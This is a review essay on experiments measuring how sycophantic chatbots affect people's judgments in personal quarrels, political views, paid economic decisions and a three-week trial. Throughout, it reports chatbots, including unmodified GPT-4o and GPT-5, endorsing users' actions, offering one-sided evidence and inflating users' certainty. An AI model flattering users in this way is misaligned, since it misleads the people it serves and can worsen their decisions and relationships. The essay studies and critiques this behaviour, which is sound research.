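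In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. This is a large difference, and writing an apology is closer to making one than ticking a box is. But the messages come from the imagined quarrels, so nobody had to send one to a real person. The instructions also asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which may have encouraged them to adopt the verdict they had just read. Cheng and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory.

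They also searched the live conversations for an explanation. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned how the other person might see things in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the critical one did so far more often. A user who feels bad about leaving out a sibling might be told eight times that the choice made sense without hearing how the sibling might have felt. Every sentence in such a conversation could be true, as with the truthful but selective chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

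Participants did not seem to recognise the flattery. In their written comments, 7% of those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot called it objective, unbiased or similar, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the critical one. They also rated the sycophantic chatbot as more competent and more honest. In the study by Rehani and colleagues, by contrast, people who read someone else's conversation trusted a chatbot less the more obsequious it seemed. People may find it harder to recognise flattery when they are the ones being flattered, although the two studies differ in other ways.

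### How much of the effect comes from criticism

These experiments compared praise with condemnation, and participants gave ratings only after the conversation, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

This matters most for the live chat. In the imagined quarrels, the forum had found the user at fault, so by that standard the critical reply was correct and the sycophantic one misleading. No one had judged the quarrels in the live chat, and Cheng and colleagues had deliberately asked for ambiguous cases, in which reasonable people could take either side. The critical chatbot was instructed to tell every participant, politely, that their actions were unjustified. Someone who had left a sibling out of a party for a good reason had to defend the decision. If that person came away feeling less in the right, their judgment had become worse. The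 average difference of 1.03 points includes people like this as well as people who were at fault and should have apologised.

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot, reasoning that people tend to hear approval in neutral replies. But if a neutral reply works much like approval, then a sycophantic chatbot does little more harm than a neutral one.

The sycophantic condition was a reasonable stand-in for the products people were using in 2025. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from the live chat and had them write the next reply. Without any instruction to flatter, both models endorsed the users' actions about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did. The experiment thus shows what would change if those products became critical of their users. But no company is likely to release a chatbot that tells every user they were wrong. A more realistic alternative is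 one that lets the user explain and then asks what the other person in the conflict thought.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested something closer to this in a preregistered follow-up study of 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Participants had one conversation about a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. For the neutral chatbot, GPT-4o first wrote a reply without any instruction to take sides, and a second pass then removed any validating or affirming language. The second pass was necessary because a model tends to side with the user even without instructions to do so.

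Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not lead people to blame the other person more, nor did it make them worse at considering that person's perspective. In another of the team's experiments, with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored much higher than the neutral one for making users feel validated and recognised (d = 0.73). Similarity between the two chatbots is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of an effect on blame.

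If the two groups were of equal size, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.17. It would very probably have detected an effect half as large as the one on feeling in the right in Cheng and colleagues' live chat.

The two results are compatible, however, because Ibrahim and colleagues measured blame and perspective-taking, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured whether people felt they were in the right and meant to make amends. Someone can come to feel that going to the art show was fine without blaming their partner for being upset. A neutral chatbot might still have left people more willing to apologise than a sycophantic one.

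In the follow-up, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were no worse at seeing the other side than people who had talked to the neutral one. That is harder to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' proposal if it means that flattery works mainly by narrowing people's attention to themselves. A simpler explanation is that users think about the other person more when a chatbot prompts them to, and otherwise carry on as they would have anyway. The harm would then be mostly that users miss a chance to be corrected, as in Batista and Griffiths's number game.

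### Intentions, apologies and warning labels

Cheng and colleagues did not check whether anyone later apologised. The half-point fall in willingness to repair the relationship may have led fewer people to contact the other person, or it may have faded within hours. At the end, participants learned that the researchers had assigned the chatbot's opinion and that it was not a judgment of what they had done. This was ethically right, but it would have made any later measurement hard to interpret.

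*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) later used the same kind of live chat to test labels as a remedy. The preregistered study recruited 2,800 people and had those with a personal dispute discuss it with a sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. One group saw no label above the chat, another saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI and not a human, a third saw a warning that it was sycophantic, and a fourth saw the same warning with a statement of the social and psychological harms. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

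Unlike the informed users that Chandra and colleagues simulated, the real users in this experiment seem to have accepted the warning but not applied it to themselves. Another possible explanation is that they already believed they were in the right and the chatbot only agreed with them, in which case their ratings would have been the same with or without a label. Everyone in the study talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so it cannot show how much the chatbot influenced them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a group that talked to a neutral chatbot or to none.

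### Politics

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked people for their political opinions before and after a conversation with a chatbot. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total and included a control group, so they could separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism.

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a sycophantic version that affirmed their views, another with a disagreeable version that questioned their views and presented other perspectives, and a third with GPT-4o without extra instructions. The control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. All participants rated their support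 for gun control and their certainty about it before and after the conversation, and the researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans roughly balanced.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, repeated this with GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It dropped the unmodified chatbot and split the sycophantic and disagreeable ones into versions that offered facts and versions that only agreed or disagreed.

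People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot became more extreme, meaning that their opinions moved further from the middle of the scale, and more certain. Iyer quotes increases of 2.68 points in extremity and 4.04 percentage points in certainty. These shifts are modest. A supporter of gun control at 80 on a 100-point scale would move to about 83, which would be hard to notice in a conversation and would probably not change a vote. Millions of small shifts in both directions could still widen the distance between political camps if they last, but ratings taken immediately after a chat don't measure whether they do.

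The disagreeable chatbot decreased both extremity and certainty, according to the abstract by Rathje and colleagues. Criticism therefore again contributed to the difference between the two chatbots. A little over half of the difference in extremity came from the sycophantic chatbot making people's views more extreme, and the rest came from the disagreeable one making them less so.

The quarrel experiments had no neutral condition, but if the same proportions held there, flattery itself would account for a little over half a point of the 1.03-point difference in how strongly participants felt they were in the right. That is only a guess, because flattery may affect a person's opinion on gun control quite differently from a grievance against a sister. Still, it suggests that flattery probably does affect ordinary people, but less than the published comparison implies.

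The third experiment helps explain how the chatbots changed people's opinions. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme views than people who had talked to the disagreeable one. When the chatbots validated or disagreed without supplying facts, there was no such difference. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts changed how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation made people enjoy the conversation.

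This fits the formal models and the number game, where the choice of evidence seemed to matter more than praise. If praise is mostly harmless and selective evidence is not, a dry, well-sourced answer that lists only the arguments for the user's side would mislead users more than praise such as "Great question!" would. A company that makes its chatbot less effusive may then fix what irritates users but leave the more important problem in place.

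The same result makes the quarrel experiments slightly puzzling, since a chatbot has no statistics about a personal conflict. But it can still give reasons. In the pregnancy case, for example, the sycophantic chatbot pointed out that the man had tried to share the news discreetly and that emotions are unpredictable. These points are a kind of one-sided evidence, and they may have persuaded people more than the friendly tone did, since tone made no significant difference to their judgments.

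### Self-image and the appearance of neutrality

Sycophantic chatbots also improved people's opinion of themselves. After talking to one, participants in a study by Rathje and colleagues placed themselves further above the average person on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. The conversation had been about politics, so flattering people's opinions seems to have also improved their view of their own character.

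Whether this inflated self-image counts as harm is debatable. Pleasant company can also make people feel cleverer than they are, and a short-lived boost may even do some good. Inflated confidence in one's own judgment would be more worrying if it made people less likely to check a claim or consult a doctor, but these experiments did not test that.

Participants regarded the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. Supporters and opponents of gun control, for example, are both likely to think a chatbot is being factual when it gives only arguments for their own side. People seem to judge a source's fairness partly by how well it matches what they already believe. A user who avoids chatbots that seem biased, in order to avoid being manipulated, could therefore end up choosing the most sycophantic one.

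In all three experiments, people preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them when they could. But the alternative was a chatbot that argued with them, which most people would rather avoid, so this preference does not show that they would choose flattery over a balanced answer. The ratings of trust and quality in the quarrel experiments have the same limitation.

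The researchers tested four topics and four models, so the results are less likely to depend on one topic or one company's model. The study has circulated as a preprint since September 2025, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026) still cites the first version.

### What an unmodified chatbot does

Most people never tell their chatbot to flatter them, so the unmodified condition is closest to ordinary use. According to Iyer's summary of Rathje and colleagues' research, the unmodified model did not significantly increase the extremity of people's views, although the researchers had predicted that it would. On this evidence, one conversation about gun control with an ordinary chatbot in 2025 did not measurably radicalise an ordinary person.

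A smaller experiment on relationships suggests the opposite. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"; Lee, 2026) reports a study in which Braden Hall and William Hart asked 438 people to pick a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model without special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot better, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth.

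The unmodified chatbot was close to the validating one in how much people liked it, how much they enjoyed the conversation and how deeply they engaged with the problem. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed people's actions in quarrels about as often as a chatbot instructed to do so.

The topic of conversation may explain the difference. Developers have good reason to keep a chatbot even-handed on abortion or gun control, where taking sides would anger many of their customers. In a personal conflict, the chatbot gets only the user's account, and the other person is unlikely to complain to the company. An unmodified chatbot could therefore be fairly balanced about politics and still take the user's side in personal conflicts. The studies also measured different things. Hall and Hart looked at how people experienced the conversation, while Rathje and colleagues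 looked at whether their opinions changed. People might enjoy an agreeable conversation about their partner as much as a flattering one without changing their opinions.

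## Experiments on decisions with money and risk

The experiments on conflicts and politics mostly recorded opinions and intentions, which participants could state without consequence. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann had people make decisions that could affect their pay. They ran the preregistered experiment in March 2026 with 1,510 American adults from Prolific. One condition had no chatbot, which let them measure how an ordinary chatbot affects decisions that people would otherwise make alone.

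### Thirty tasks and a stated leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann took their 30 tasks from an earlier study by other economists, so they could not choose tasks to suit a particular result. In one task, participants had $3 and decided how much to send to a stranger. The amount sent would double, but it had a 10% chance of being lost. In other tasks, they estimated a taxpayer's bill, forecast the stock market, or decided how many tedious counting jobs to do at 25 cents each. At the end, the researchers picked one of each person's tasks at random and carried out the decision, although a few tasks were hypothetical.

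Each participant did ten tasks. After reading about each one, they said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". In about a third of the tasks, they then made their decision without a chat. In the others, they first talked for about three minutes to either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Both ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the more sycophantic one differed only in having an extra instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The first message to the chatbot stated the participant's leaning so that the chatbot could agree with it.

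The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the various choices, such as the hourly wage (a reason to do more counting jobs) and boredom (a reason to do fewer). Another language model then marked which ones came up in each conversation. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the figures were 59 points and 77%.

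### Divergence and convergence

If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann call this divergence, and the opposite convergence. In the example below, people divide $1,000 between a stock fund and a savings account. The dollar amounts are invented, with a standard deviation of $200, but the last two rows use the average effects the researchers found across all 30 tasks.

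| | Leaning towards stocks: invests | Leaning towards savings: invests | Gap | Change in gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $600 | $400 | $200 | |
| Divergence, as critics fear | $620 | $380 | $240 | +0.20 |
| Ordinary chatbot | $577 | $421 | $156 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | $598 | $404 | $194 | −0.03 |

The ordinary chatbot thus narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of those the change was at least marginally significant. It widened by a marginally significant amount in only one task, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, one such result could easily be due to chance.

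Extra sycophancy removed nearly all of this convergence, but it did not produce divergence. After talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, people were about as far apart as they were without any chat. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only the two chatbots, they would have correctly found that sycophancy drives people apart by 0.18 standard deviations, but they would have missed that neither chatbot left people further apart than deciding alone. The experiments on personal conflicts had no control group that decided without a chatbot.

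The estimate of 0.22 is probably somewhat too high because three of the tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. Someone who leans towards cooperating and then gets confused can only switch to not cooperating, so confusion alone would look like convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with ratings of how sure people were about the best option, the estimate fell to 0.14, still clearly different from zero.

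The researchers surveyed 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted, contrary to the results, that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge. The specialists had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have made them more pessimistic.

A cautious saver and an adventurous one can both be making the right choice for themselves, so convergence is not always an improvement. But in the seven tasks with an objectively correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced them by 0.10 or 0.04, depending on the statistical controls, and only the 0.10 reduction was statistically significant.

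The effects on confidence were less reassuring. Both chatbots made people surer that they had chosen well. In the tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic one raised this confidence by 0.20 standard deviations and the other by 0.13. The more sycophantic chatbot also made people surer that the right choice lay on the side they had first favoured. On this measure, people who had first favoured opposite sides ended up 0.12 standard deviations further apart than without a chat, although their choices did not diverge. This may partly explain why the experiments on conflicts and politics look more worrying, since they measured how right or how certain people felt, and extra flattery increased that kind of conviction here too.

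### The tasks that involved risk

Seven of the 30 tasks involved risk:

- dividing $1,000 between savings and a stock fund
- putting a price on a lottery ticket
- stating what chance of winning would make a lottery as good as a safe payment
- paying for an unreliable hint about a coin toss
- deciding how much cola to produce before knowing the demand
- saving water for a season with uncertain weather
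- paying to vote in an election that might be decided without you

The table shows how the gap changed, compared with no chat, in these tasks and the others. It uses the stricter measure, which is based on ratings of certainty instead of two-option choices. Brackets show approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Tasks | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.14 (−0.21 to −0.06) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.07) |
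| 7 with risk | −0.09 (−0.23 to 0.06) | +0.05 (−0.11 to 0.20) |
| 23 without risk | −0.16 (−0.24 to −0.07) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.06) |

Neither chatbot had a significant effect in the tasks with risk, and the effects there did not differ significantly from those in the other tasks. But the intervals are wide, so the more sycophantic chatbot could still have caused a small divergence in risky decisions, of up to about 0.20 standard deviations.

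The gap also cannot show whether people took more risk overall. If a chatbot persuaded everyone to move another $100 into the stock fund, both groups would take more risk, but the gap would stay the same.

Two conversations about the stock fund illustrate the advice. A participant who leaned towards savings told the ordinary chatbot that a 15% fall would bother them. The chatbot suggested keeping 80% in savings, and the participant did so. Another participant, who leaned towards the fund, asked the more sycophantic chatbot what to do in case the market did badly. Despite its instructions, the chatbot suggested that an even split might bring some peace of mind. The participant invested $650.

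The stakes were low. If the computer picked this task for payment, the participant would receive the value of the investment a year later, divided by 350. Someone who put the whole $1,000 into the fund would lose about 43 cents if it fell by 15%.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot advice about larger sums in *AI Financial Advice*. They found that following GPT-5.2's recommendations would lead people to hold more diversified stock funds, reduce their share of stocks as they age and keep larger emergency savings. Economists generally consider all of this sensible. But men and women received different advice about stocks, and two-thirds of the gap came from differences in their prompts. A user who asks in a way that invites a certain answer may therefore get it, even from a chatbot whose advice is sound on average.

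### Do users correct for flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann explain convergence by suggesting that people learn something from the chatbot and make allowance for its flattery. In their model, two users hold different views about the same question. The chatbot has some information of its own and shades its answer towards whatever each user already thinks. The users know roughly how much it does this, so they subtract the expected slant and then combine what remains with their own view. The gap between them changes by:

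change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Here w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that users give the chatbot's information. If the slant is exactly what users expect, the first term in the brackets is zero and the gap must shrink, however large the slant is.

Suppose an optimist expects a $100 investment to be worth $140 in three years, while a pessimist expects it to be worth $100. The chatbot's honest estimate is $120. Both users expect the chatbot to shift its answer $10 toward their own estimate, so they correct for that and give the corrected answer the same weight as their own.

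| Actual slant | Optimist hears | Pessimist hears | Optimist's final forecast | Pessimist's final forecast | Gap (originally $40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $130 | $110 | $130 | $110 | $20 |
| $20 | $140 | $100 | $135 | $105 | $30 |
| $35 | $155 | $85 | $142.50 | $97.50 | $45 |

In the first row, both users work out that the chatbot's unslanted estimate is $120, and they move towards each other. In the second row, the chatbot slants its answers towards them more than they expect, so they correct too little and converge less, as people did with the more sycophantic chatbot. They end up further apart than they began only in the third row, where the unexpected part of the slant is more than half the original gap.

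Several results fit this account. People converged less when more of the chatbot's arguments supported their view, and more when it gave more checkable facts or, in tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to that answer. Conlon and Schwardmann found little support for other explanations. Convergence was unrelated to the length of the chat, which suggests that extra time to think was not the cause, and praise did not seem to make people more receptive to criticism. These analyses were exploratory, and they compare conversations that participants helped to shape.

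The same results would also appear if users made no allowance for flattery, because even a slanted chatbot gave 38% of its considerations to the other side and could do the arithmetic in the tax task. In an earlier abstract, from May 2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* gave this simpler explanation, that sycophancy was "generally outweighed by the informativeness of AI advice". Which explanation is right would matter if companies made their chatbots more flattering. Users who correct for flattery would learn to correct more, and its influence would fade, but that influence would last if the information in the advice merely outweighs the flattery.

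No one asked the participants how much flattery they expected, and other evidence suggests that people often underestimate it. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased, and players in Batista and Griffiths's number game seemed to treat the chatbot's examples as a fair sample. Warning labels also did not reduce sycophantic chatbots' influence in personal conflicts.

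The way people weighed arguments also doesn't clearly show scepticism. In chats with the ordinary chatbot, each supporting argument moved people about as far as each opposing one, and possibly further. Someone who suspected flattery would presumably pay more attention when the chatbot disagreed. The model can account for this result because, in the model, users subtract a fixed amount and then react equally to every further argument, but few people are likely to think that way. The experiment provides stronger evidence that ordinary advice was useful than that users saw through the flattery.

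### What a three-minute chat can miss

Participants in this experiment exchanged about nine short messages with the chatbot about a decision they had first heard of minutes earlier. About 86% sent the researchers' pre-written opening message unchanged. People who worry about sycophancy are usually thinking of someone who talks to a chatbot for weeks about something that matters to them. It may be much easier to change your mind about a hypothetical farmer's water supply than about your marriage or a business you have put your savings into. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identity.

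The researchers checked whether the chatbot was unusually balanced because its instructions mentioned a research study and asked for brief replies. Removing either instruction barely changed the share of supporting considerations in its first reply, which fell from 64% to 62%. But these tests could not show how a chatbot behaves once it has information about its user. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that adding two weeks of a person's everyday chatbot conversations made four of the five models tested more agreeable. A short profile of the user in the model's memory had the largest effect.

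The average could also hide a badly affected minority. It would still be −0.22 if the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among 95% of people but widened it by 0.60 among the other 5%, such as people with paranoid thoughts or mania. Each participant used each chatbot for only three or four tasks, too few to identify them, and the researchers did not compare participants by mental health.

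The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that an ordinary chatbot makes most people's everyday decisions more extreme, but it provides very little evidence about psychologically vulnerable people.

### Do people want more flattery?

The effects on decisions could grow if companies made their chatbots more sycophantic. To check for this, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages for all 30 tasks, with each possible leaning, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models in leading products as of September 2026. All 102 gave more supporting than opposing considerations. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot. They found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. The comparison covered only first replies to questions about economic decisions,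 so it is not evidence of how the same models would respond to a user in distress or in a conversation that has gone on for hours.

Companies' incentive to add flattery depends on whether users want it. After each chat, participants rated the conversation on five-point scales and said whether they would like the same chatbot for a later task. The researchers put this choice into effect for 1% of them, so it was not entirely hypothetical. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although this difference was only marginally significant. The effects are tiny, but none of them suggests that people wanted more flattery.

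Other studies found a clear preference for sycophancy. Participants in the conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the critical one, and in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 54.6% of 500 people chose a sycophantic chatbot over neutral and challenging ones. But the alternatives in those studies were less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether people wanted more agreement than they were already getting.

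In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy topics, including a four-day working week, with GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed the model to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic, and they also tested an ordinary version without any of these instructions. People were more satisfied with the ordinary version than with the accuracy-first one, rating them 4.41 and 3.76 out of 5 on average, and they also trusted it more. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

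The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on tests where a neutral model would score 50%. People seem to like agreement up to roughly the level current products provide, and to gain little from more. If so, companies have little commercial reason to make chatbots more flattering, but risk annoying customers by making them less flattering.

With about 50 people in each group, Naveed and Fain could have missed a small preference for extra flattery. Their instructions also changed the chatbot's tone along with its willingness to disagree, so users may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its content. In a second experiment, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The accuracy-first version did not lead to measurably better emails, so its candour had no obvious benefit to make up for its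 tone.

It is also unclear whether people would still like an agreeable answer if they knew it was wrong. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) is a registered experiment designed to test this, with a planned sample of 800 Americans. Participants answer multiple-choice questions, then rate AI replies that vary in whether they agree with the participant and whether they are correct. Some participants learn the correct answer before rating the reply, and others learn it afterwards. Comparing the two groups should show whether people value agreement for its own sake or mistake it for accuracy. The results do not appear to be public yet.

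### Dangerous and dishonest choices

No published experiments seem to test whether a chatbot's approval makes people more likely to stop taking a medication, ignore a symptom, gamble or break the law. Such studies would be hard to justify because they would require randomly assigning some patients to a chatbot that praises them for stopping their medication. For a similar reason, Naveed and Fain limited their chatbots to topics they considered harmless.

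We know more about what chatbots say than about what people then do. For example, Cheng and colleagues found that models often endorsed questionable plans, but the study did not test whether a chatbot's approval would lead anyone to carry out such a plan.

The closest evidence comes from the eight tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann classed as moral. In one, the participant played a financial adviser who could earn more by hiding from a customer that an investment was poor. Others involved sharing money with a stranger or contributing to a group fund. Across these tasks, neither chatbot significantly changed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions.

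The more sycophantic chatbot moved people who already leaned towards the higher option, usually the more generous one, a further 0.14 standard deviations towards it. People who leaned the other way did not become significantly more or less generous. This is one of many results and could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that flattery made people more selfish. People could gain at most a few dollars by being selfish, so these tasks are a poor guide to whether someone would commit fraud with a chatbot's approval.

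## Studies of repeated use over weeks and months

Participants in the experiments described so far spent minutes with a chatbot, but many users return to the same one several times a week. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues report a preregistered three-week trial, which they describe as the first experiment to track the effects of sycophancy over time. Other researchers have followed chatbot users for a month or even a year, but they studied chatbot use in general.

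### Twelve conversations in three weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 American adults through Prolific, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and 1,364 took part. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week, each of 7 to 20 turns. They chose topics from 16 prompts, all about doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Uncritical support could do real damage in such cases, so the trial had a good chance of detecting the effects of sycophancy.

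All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone. As in the team's follow-up study on blame, a second pass removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Each conversation with the challenging chatbot began with a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions.

The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two chatbots had the same effect.

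| Outcome | Difference (d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family | +0.19 | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | 0.719 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | 0.263 |
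| Rating oneself above people one knows | +0.11 | 0.080 |

People were still more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than the chatbot, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. If someone using the neutral chatbot rated their inclination to ask friends at 5 and the chatbot at 4, a similar person using the sycophantic one might rate them at 5 and 4.37. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, with little sign that it grew from week to week.

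Whether this shift is harmful depends on the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot gave more self-focused and less prosocial advice than the other two. Its users also reported stronger intentions to follow that advice, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. However, the three chatbots did not differ in their effect on users' emotional well-being over the trial.

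The drop in social satisfaction is closer to what most people would call harm. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction averaged 5.51 with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person using the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Before the trial, the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. With so many outcomes, a few may differ by chance, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

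Most of the main outcomes showed no effect. People did not become less humble about their own opinions. They also did not place themselves further above the average person, although participants in Rathje and colleagues' study did after political conversations. With about 340 people in each group, the trial makes moderate or large effects on these outcomes unlikely, but it could easily have missed an effect of 0.1.

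As in the single-conversation experiments, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their own views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. Even after up to 12 conversations about questionable decisions, the difference seems to have come mostly from the chatbot that challenged users.

### The missing comparison

The trial included a group without a chatbot, but the article does not report how the group with the sycophantic chatbot compared with it. A full comparison of social satisfaction would have been impossible, because the researchers asked about it weekly and people without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys.

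This leaves the cause of the lower satisfaction uncertain. If people without a chatbot would have averaged 5.7, the sycophantic chatbot made its users less satisfied. If they would have averaged 5.5, it had no effect, and the neutral chatbot made its users more satisfied, perhaps by helping them see a friend's side of things. The article's title suggests that sycophancy lowered satisfaction, but the results fit both explanations equally well.

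Ibrahim and colleagues think that a chatbot's easy understanding makes friends seem worse by comparison. People felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. Statistically, this smaller gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the researchers randomised only the chatbots, so the dissatisfaction could have come first. Someone who is unhappy with their friends may, for that reason, feel that a chatbot understands them nearly as well.

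Dropout is a smaller worry, since 84.3% of the people with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly among the three chatbots. In the group without a chatbot, 90% completed both surveys. The researchers analyzed people in their assigned groups and used a statistical method that allows for missing answers. The method assumes that, after accounting for people's recorded answers, leaving was unrelated to how they would have replied. The results could be misleading if people left because a conversation had upset them, but dropout of this size is unlikely to have created the main results.

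Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can have "lasting effects even on the median user". The trial supports this only in part. It ended after three weeks, and no one checked whether the effects outlasted the conversations. The average difference could also come from a badly affected minority, with no effect on the median user.

### Effort, and the choice of chatbot

Three shorter studies by the same team help explain why people might come to prefer a sycophantic chatbot. In one, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much various kinds of support would matter to them, either from someone close or from an AI. They cared much more about understanding (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) when it came from a person, but valued practical information about equally from either source. A sycophantic chatbot therefore offers a kind of support that people say they want mainly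 from other people.

In another study, 592 people chose someone they would normally turn to about a problem, then discussed the problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Afterwards, those with the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). If they then skipped the conversation with that person, they might miss an objection the chatbot hadn't raised. But the researchers didn't record whether the conversations took place or took more effort, and people who felt they had talked enough may simply have felt better.

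The researchers also let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, for three turns each. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of people to continue with, compared with about 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective, but people mentioned useful advice about equally often whichever chatbot they chose. The order in which people tried the chatbots did not explain the preference. After three turns, people could tell how pleasant a chatbot was but could hardly know whether its advice worked.

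### Trials of using a chatbot or going without

People seem to act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Some had a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, and 75% of them later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being did not differ from that of a control group.

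However, these participants received mostly sensible advice, as automated checks of the transcripts found that GPT-4o rarely violated good practice on safety. The trial suggests that a single session with an ordinary chatbot has little lasting effect on how people feel. High compliance would be more troubling if the chatbot had approved of a bad plan, but the trial did not test this.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

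The March 2025 version of the paper described some effects of these conditions. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, is the one to rely on, and it reports that none of them was significant. The researchers did not vary how much the chatbot agreed with people, and a chatbot with an engaging voice can sound warm and eager while telling someone that they are wrong. The null result is therefore not evidence that sycophancy is harmless.

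The link between heavier use and loneliness in this trial does not show which caused the other. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people to use chatbots less.

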